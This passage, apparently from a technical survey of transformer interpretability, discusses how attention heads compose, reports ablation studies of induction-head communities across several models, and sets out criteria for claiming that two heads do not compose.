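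An analyst can use the weights to check a patch by splitting the direction into a part inside the later head's read subspace and a part orthogonal to it, then repeating the patch with only the first part. If the effect mostly disappears, as it did for the MLP in layer 8, the original patch was probably misleading.

### A community of heads drawn from the weights

In one case, overlap in the weights did predict function. Wang built a graph of the heads in GPT-2 small, linking two heads if at least one of the 1,051 unusually high composition scores was for that pair. A standard algorithm for finding densely linked groups divided the graph into five communities. One of them, with 30 heads, contained all five known induction heads.

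Wang ablated this community by fixing each head's averaged values at their mean, so the heads still wrote a constant vector but nothing that depended on the text. This removed 94.7% of the induction gain. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads from each layer removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9% across five sets. The model still failed to predict random tokens in the first block, but now it also failed to predict their repetition. Its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51, so the ablation did some damage beyond induction.

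The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8% of the gain, and the other 25 heads accounted for 72.9%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the two groups' contributions must overlap. Removing either group badly damages copying, as expected if the induction heads depend on others in the community. Previous-token head 4.11 alone accounted for only 1.9%, even though it has the highest K-composition score with every induction head. Wang attributes this to redundancy, since other heads can take over when one is missing. High overlap was therefore better at identifying a group of heads that matters collectively than at identifying individual heads the model needs.

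Wang chose this community because it contained heads whose function researchers already knew from how those heads behave, so he did not learn what the community does from the weights. He did not test the functions of the other four communities. The experiment also tests strong connections rather than weak ones, so it does not measure whether avoidant pairs influence each other less than other pairs do.

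Wang repeated the ablation in five other models, with new random controls for all six models. Some controls matched the number of heads in each layer, as before. Others matched only the total number and used heads from outside the community. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each ablation removed.

| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Controls matched by layer | Controls matched by size |
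|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The evidence is strongest for GPT-2 small and medium, where ablating the control heads had almost no effect. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five induction heads alone removed less than 5% of the gain, so the community includes important heads that a search for individual heads would have missed. The GPT-Neo-125M results provide no support, because ablating random heads did nearly as much damage as ablating the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and half the heads in the layer-matched controls belong to it,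 so only the size-matched controls give a fair comparison.

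## What missing composition means for analysing a model

If two heads do not compose, an analyst can study each without the other. In the extreme case where no two heads compose, a model without MLPs and normalisation is equivalent to a single layer, however many layers it has. Trained models are far from this extreme, but it shows what composition contributes and how much losing some of it simplifies a model.

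### A model without composition is one layer deep

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a two-layer attention-only model without composition is a one-layer model with extra heads. The same holds for any number of layers. Suppose a model has no MLPs and no normalisation, and Q-, K- and V-composition are all exactly zero for every pair of heads in different layers. Let x⁰_i be the starting vector at position i.

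1. When a later head r reads position i, the stream there is x⁰_i plus the outputs of earlier heads. Each output has the form W_OV,w u, where w is the earlier head and u is some vector.
2. Multiplying out the attention score x_i^T W_QK,r x_j gives (x⁰_i)^T W_QK,r x⁰_j and many other terms. Each of the others contains W_QK,r W_OV,w, or the transpose of W_QK,r^T W_OV,w, for some earlier head w, so it is zero. This includes terms in which one earlier head enters through the query and a different one through the key.
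3. The scores are therefore the ones the head would compute from the starting vectors alone, and the softmax turns them into the same attention pattern A.
4. The head writes Σ_j A_ij W_OV,r x_j. Because W_OV,r W_OV,w is zero for every earlier head, this equals Σ_j A_ij W_OV,r x⁰_j.

If no head composes with an earlier one, every head writes what it would write in the first layer, and the final stream is the starting vector plus the sum of these outputs. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads is then equivalent to a one-layer model with 144 heads. Similarly, if no head in one layer composes with any head in the layer just before it, the two layers can merge into one, regardless of the rest of the model.

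The first step fails in a model with MLPs, because the residual stream then also contains MLP outputs, which can relay what earlier heads wrote. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix has 3,072 columns in a 768-dimensional space. If these columns span the space, no later head can be orthogonal to all of them, so information from earlier heads can reach any later head through the MLP.

Normalisation has a smaller effect. It changes the score to (x⁰_i)^T W_QK,r x⁰_j / (σ_i σ_j), where σ_i and σ_j are the divisors at the two positions and depend on everything earlier heads wrote. Each head then differs from its one-layer counterpart only by one scaling factor per position.

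Elhage and colleagues describe the heads of a one-layer attention-only model as tables of skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together change the probability of the next one. A head cannot adjust each skip-trigram independently, because how strongly it attends depends only on the earlier and current tokens, and its effect on the prediction depends only on the earlier and next tokens. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues also found many such errors in trained one-layer models.

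### What a single layer cannot do cheaply

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can do induction. In their task, the output at each position is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer transformer has h heads, vectors of length m and p bits of precision per number, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to the input length n. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, and its precision only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

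The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending a message. Alice has k bits, Bob has a number between 1 and k, and Bob must find out the bit at that place. If only Alice can send a message, she has to send at least k bits, since she does not know which one Bob needs. Now let them build an input together. Each of Alice's bits follows a marker, which is "?" at Bob's chosen place and 0 everywhere else, and the input ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the input is

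0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token after the earlier "?" is 0, which is Alice's second bit, so a model that solves the task gives Bob his answer.

To compute the final output, Bob needs the contribution of Alice's tokens to each head's weighted average. In a one-layer model, the key and value at each of Alice's positions depend only on the token there and its position. Alice can therefore summarise her part for each head as one average vector and one number for its total weight, without knowing where Bob put the "?". The summaries take hmp bits in total, up to a constant factor, and they must carry at least k bits, which is about n/2.

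A previous-token head would make this summary impossible, because the key at each of Alice's positions would then include the marker before it, which only Bob knows. Induction heads rely on this K-composition. The result holds for any functions that produce the queries, keys and values, and for any function that turns the final vector at a position into an output, so adding an MLP after the attention layer does not help.

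The bound describes how hmp must grow with input length, and it does not rule out induction in a one-layer model of realistic size. With 144 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers, hmp is about 1.8 million, far above GPT-2 small's limit of 1,024 tokens. Training results are more relevant at that scale. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier work in which two-layer transformers learned the task but one-layer transformers were hard to train on it.

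Some tasks need more than one lookup. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) defines a version of the induction task in which each answer becomes the next thing to look up. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the "a" before the final one is followed by "b", so one lookup gives "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two lookups give "c". Single layers have similar limits on tasks other than induction, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites one for Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets.

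### Removing the subspace that joins two heads

If induction depends on K-composition, removing the directions that connect previous-token heads to induction heads should stop a model from copying. Song, Xu and Zhong tested this in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*.

They first trained a two-layer model, with one head per layer and no MLPs, on sequences of 64 tokens that contained a repeated segment. For a stricter test, they used longer segments and a different token distribution. Around step 2,000, the error fell sharply on both kinds of sequence, and the ten strongest directions that the first head wrote aligned with the ten strongest that the second head's keys read. Until then, the two sets had been about as unrelated as at the start of training.

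A one-layer model trained on the same data learned only how common each token was, even after 20,000 steps. The two-layer model did not pass the stricter test within 20,000 steps when the training data drew its repeated segments from a pool of fewer than 740. With small pools, it memorised the segments instead.

The researchers then looked in ten pretrained models, from GPT-2 to several with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a "bridge", which is their name for one subspace that connects many heads. They stacked the QK matrices of selected induction heads and took the strongest directions on the key side, 50 in GPT-2 and about 5% of the width in the other models. They edited the quarter of all heads that attended most like induction heads in two ways. One edit removed the bridge from what these heads' keys could read, and the other removed everything except the bridge.

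The task was to predict the third copy of a random segment. Removing the bridge sharply reduced accuracy, while keeping only the bridge reduced it mildly. The bridge in GPT-2 has 50 dimensions, and deleting these from the keys did much more harm than deleting the other 718. Results were similar for three other tasks, including the indirect-object task.

These results show that the edited heads depend on a small part of the stream, but they do not isolate the effect of composition. Song and colleagues estimated the bridge from what the induction heads read rather than what the previous-token heads write, so removing it also blocks anything else in those directions, such as parts of the token embeddings. A narrower test would remove only the previous-token heads' outputs from the keys.

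A model can also do a task without the composed heads that normally help with it. Song and colleagues switched off 50 induction heads by setting their attention to zero. This hardly changed accuracy on the indirect-object task with ordinary names, but lowered it considerably when symbols such as "&^" replaced the names. They suggest that models can use memorised facts for familiar text and need induction heads for unfamiliar text.

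Written step-by-step reasoning also depended on induction heads. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing 100 induction heads from Llama-2-70B lowered its accuracy from 0.59 to 0.21, while removing 100 random heads lowered it to 0.52. Removing 100 induction heads from Llama-3-70B did not lower its accuracy, but removing 200 lowered it from 0.89 to 0.60.

### Counting paths

Even if only some composition is missing, a model can become easier to describe. With the attention patterns held fixed, an attention-only model without normalisation is a sum over paths from input to output. At each layer, a path either stays in the stream or passes through one of the heads. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes out a small case with two layers of one head, each attending to a single position. The final stream is a sum of eight embeddings,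 one for the token and one for the position on each of four paths:

- the direct path
- the path through the first head only
- the path through the second head only
- the path through both heads

Without V-composition the last path disappears and six embeddings remain.

In a model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads but no MLPs, a path can go through any one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer, so there are 13^12 paths, or about 23 trillion. More than three quarters of them pass through 11 or 12 heads. Without V-composition, only the direct path and one path per head remain, 145 in all.

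If V-composition is missing for only some pairs, the number of paths depends on how many still have it. A path survives only if each head on it composes with the next. When a share p of all pairs, chosen at random, has V-composition, the expected number of surviving paths is

1 + ((1 + 12p)^12 − 1) / p

| Share of pairs with V-composition | Expected number of paths |
|---|---|
| 100% | 23 trillion |
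| 35% | 1.1 billion |
| 25% | 67 million |
| 10% | 129,000 |
| 1% | 291 |
| 0% | 145 |

Ignoring all the avoidant V-pairs that Wang found in GPT-2 small would leave 35% of the pairs, which would still form about a billion paths if they were spread at random. Following each path separately is practical only when almost every pair can be ignored.

Without Q- and K-composition, earlier heads do not influence a later head's attention pattern. In an attention-only model, the later head's score for two positions then depends only on the tokens and positions themselves, apart from normalisation. An analyst can tabulate the scores for pairs of tokens, as for a first-layer head, though with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries.

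### Measuring paths by length

A count of paths also says nothing about their size. Many paths can each be negligible and still matter together, and Elhage and colleagues tested for this in their two-layer model. Their test with fixed attention patterns, described earlier, avoids listing the paths because each run adds exactly one head to the longest path. If y_h(n) is what head h writes when the model includes only paths of up to n heads, then

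y_h(n + 1) = the output of head h when it reads x⁰ plus y_w(n) for every earlier head w

with y_h(0) = 0. For a 12-layer model, 13 loss values, for maximum lengths from 0 to 12, would cover all 23 trillion paths. The difference between two neighbouring values is the effect of allowing paths with one more head.

Paths through two heads added little in the two-layer model, so Elhage and colleagues concentrated on paths through single heads. They found that paths through second-layer heads mattered more than those through first-layer heads. Many second-layer heads were induction heads, whose fixed attention patterns already contained the effect of K-composition. They also expected paths through several heads to matter more in larger models, partly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

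### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

To test how much whole layers depend on one another in a larger model, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*). They used ten GSM8K problems and recorded the largest relative change at any position, so that averaging could not hide a rare dependence.

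Skipping a layer changed later layers considerably if it was in the first half of the model and much less if it was in the second, although layers in the second half were just as important for the prediction. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, most layers in the second half had barely any influence. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token, with its layers working largely independently of one another.

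They also found no sign that harder problems use more layers. The layers that mattered were about the same for easy and hard mathematics problems, and for questions that required different numbers of steps. A follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), found that the share of layers in effective use stayed stable as models grew, and that training for reasoning did not significantly increase it.

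Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, used about 200 data points from an earlier study of model size to estimate that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth. They also found that the first and last layers of Pythia-410M turned the stream vector by close to 90 degrees, while most layers in between turned it by small, similar amounts. Their explanation is that the middle layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel when added together. They tested this explanation in small networks without attention, so it may not hold for attention heads.

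These results resemble Wang's map of GPT-2 small, in which below-chance overlap is most common between heads in layers 7 to 11. But layers can also have little influence on one another without orthogonal subspaces. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of most layers in the second half are small compared with the residual stream they are added to, so skipping one layer changes the input to later layers only slightly, whatever the direction of its output. The experiments also skip each layer's MLP, not just its heads. They support the idea that late layers work fairly independently, but not that their heads are orthogonal.

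Some later work finds more combination in the middle of models. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored heads by how much information the sizes of two heads' outputs carried jointly over time that neither carried alone. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing high-scoring heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing low-scoring heads reduced it least. The measure has no direct connection to the product RW, and two heads in the same layer can score highly on it. Still, the study suggests that a model can have many fairly independent layers and depend on a smaller set of heads that combine information.

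Csordás and colleagues also ran a test closer to composition as defined here. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread through the layers in between. Strong effects on later tokens were concentrated in a few pairs of layers, not necessarily adjacent. The researchers interpret these as mechanisms similar to induction heads. A layer with little overall influence can therefore still strongly affect one later layer.

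### When a head is the wrong unit

So far, we have treated each head as a single unit that does one job. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) shows that this assumption can fail even when the model keeps its information neatly separated.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data, for which the correct predictions are known exactly, to show how transformers separate independent information. The data came from five random processes run side by side, three with three possible outputs and two with four. Each combination of outputs became one token, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, and a token's number did not indicate which five outputs it combined.

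To predict the next token, a model has to track the state of each of the five processes. Each state takes two numbers, so separate records need 10 dimensions, while a joint record of all the combinations needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Even when it was wide enough for the joint record, the trained model used about 10 dimensions, with each process in a subspace orthogonal to the others.

The ICML study found that the heads that update these records need not be equally separate. Some heads handled a single process, some shared one, and some handled several at once. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the processes. The spectrum determines how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades and whether it changes sign. It may matter because attention weights are never negative. If a token's influence alternates between positive and negative with distance,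 a single head cannot reproduce it, but two heads that write with opposite signs can.

Heads can share the work in this way because only the sum of their outputs has to match the correct update. In a small example, two heads in the same layer attend to two positions and write to two orthogonal subspaces, F and G. Head 1 writes to F with strength 0.5 and to G with strength 1.5, while head 2 writes to them with strengths 0.5 and −0.5, respectively.

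| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attention of head 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Combined weight in F | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Combined weight in G | 1.0 | 0 |

Each combined weight is the sum, over the heads, of attention weight times writing strength. For example, the combined weight on position 2 in G is 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. You can't tell from either head's attention pattern alone that G receives information only from position 1, and head 2 attends mostly to position 2.

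The study's measure, effective subspace attention, follows the same idea by combining the attention patterns with what the OV matrices write to a given subspace. This recovers a clear pattern for each process even when the individual heads look uninterpretable.

A different pair of heads could produce exactly the same result. Head 1 could attend with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and write only to F, while head 2 could attend only to position 1 and write only to G. If a later head reads only G, it composes with both heads in the original arrangement but only with head 2 in the new one. So whether head 1 composes with the later head depends on how training divided the computation between the two heads, even though the later head receives the same input in both cases.

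If two heads always have the same attention pattern, the division is even more arbitrary. The model's output then depends on their OV matrices only through the sum, so we can move part of one matrix to the other without changing any output, as long as neither exceeds the rank limit. This can create or remove composition between one of these heads and a later head.

If none of the earlier heads writes anything a later head reads, neither does any sum of their outputs. But small overlaps can add up. If 12 heads each deliver 5% of their output's length along the same direction, together they can deliver as much as 60% of one head's output. A claim based on low scores for individual pairs therefore also needs a check on the group.

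Evidence from language models is mixed. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined three forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user. For one form, adding a few directions to the residual stream reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, yet no head was dedicated to it. The behaviour came instead from heads shared with the other two forms and from general-purpose heads in early layers.

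Other results support treating heads as units of analysis. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks and found that the components they shared were mostly MLPs, while heads appeared mainly in the parts specific to one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, every induction head in Pythia-1B belonged to the core that all the circuits shared. Heads with a clear function, such as induction heads, may be better units than most other heads.

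Conclusions about particular heads may also apply to only one trained model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared models trained from different random starting weights. Heads in the middle layers differed most between runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. A researcher would need to check several training runs before claiming that one type of head generally does not compose with another.

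### What a claim of non-composition should report

Saying that two heads do not compose can mean several things, from a low composition score to a proof that one head never affects the other. A defensible claim should cover the six points below, which include reference values for GPT-2 small.

| Point | What to report | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Queries, keys and values separately | All three must be zero for no direct composition |
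| Metric | Composition score and projection kernel, with the treatment of normalisation | 0 for both if the subspaces are orthogonal |
| Baseline | Share of the chance-level overlap that remains, as well as the z-score | Chance is a score of 0.036 and a kernel of 5.33 |
| Single directions | Smallest principal angle and highest score for any part | Random subspaces typically contain directions 55 to 60 degrees apart |
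| Indirect routes | Components between the heads, and the normalisation divisor | 3,072 neurons in each MLP |
| Causal test | Effect on the later head, with the texts used | No effect through the direct route |

For the causal test, three interventions can separate the possible routes:

1. Subtract the earlier head's output from the input to the later head's queries, keys or values, and hold the divisor at its original value. Any change comes through the overlap of the two subspaces.
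2. Repeat this, but recompute the divisor. The difference from the first result is the effect of normalisation.
3. Remove the earlier head's output from the stream altogether and let every component after it respond. This adds relays through MLPs and other heads.

The analyst should measure the later head's own attention pattern and output, and include texts in which the later head attends to positions where the earlier head writes strongly. Running the same test on a pair known to compose, such as an inhibition head and a name mover, also helps, because a null result for the original pair means little if the test finds nothing for the known pair either. The analyst should also report the largest effect observed, because a statistically insignificant effect is not necessarily zero.

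Here is an invented example of such a claim, for two heads that use all their directions about equally. For keys, the composition score is 0.004 and the projection kernel is 0.06, about 1% of the chance level. Every direction the earlier head writes is at least 75 degrees from every direction the later head's keys read. On 1,000 texts, half of them chosen because the earlier head wrote strongly on them, subtracting its output from the later head's keys changed no attention weight by more than 0.01. Removing the earlier head altogether changed some weights by 0.2. These results would be good evidence against direct K-composition between the two heads, but the last one would mean that the later head still depends on the earlier one by another route.
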